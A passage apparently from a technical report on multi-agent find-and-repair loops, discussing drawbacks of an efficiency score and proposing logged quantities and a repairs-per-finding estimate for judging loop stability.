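The score has drawbacks as a measure of stability. It does not count how often the agents undid each other's work before reaching a repair, except through the time lost. It also penalises an agent for doing more than the task seemed to need. With the suggested settings, one unnecessary level of planning halves the planning part of the efficiency score. Extra verification also lowers the score, though someone worried about induced faults might want it.

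An operator could learn more about stability by logging four quantities:

| Quantity | How to measure it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Reopened findings | Share of closed findings that the finder later proves again | The share keeps rising |
| Repairs per original finding | Total repair attempts divided by the findings that started them | The number keeps rising |
| Reversals | Changes that restore something an agent had removed | They come at regular intervals |
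| Time between change and feedback | Time from a change until a measurement reflects it | It exceeds the time between the agent's actions |

The second quantity roughly shows how close the loop is to growing without limit. If clearing each original finding takes *R* repairs on average, each repair leaves or creates an average of 1 − 1/*R* reported faults. That is 0.5 with two repairs per original finding and 0.9 with ten. The estimate is reliable only once the agents have finished with a batch of findings, because unfinished chains make *R* look too low. The operator also has to record which earlier repair, if any, led to each new finding.

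When reversals are regular, the operator can use their spacing to estimate the delay, and then make the fixer wait longer between corrections. Low numbers in the logs are less informative, because a weak finder can make a harmful fixer look stable, so the operator needs to compare the logs with random re-checks.
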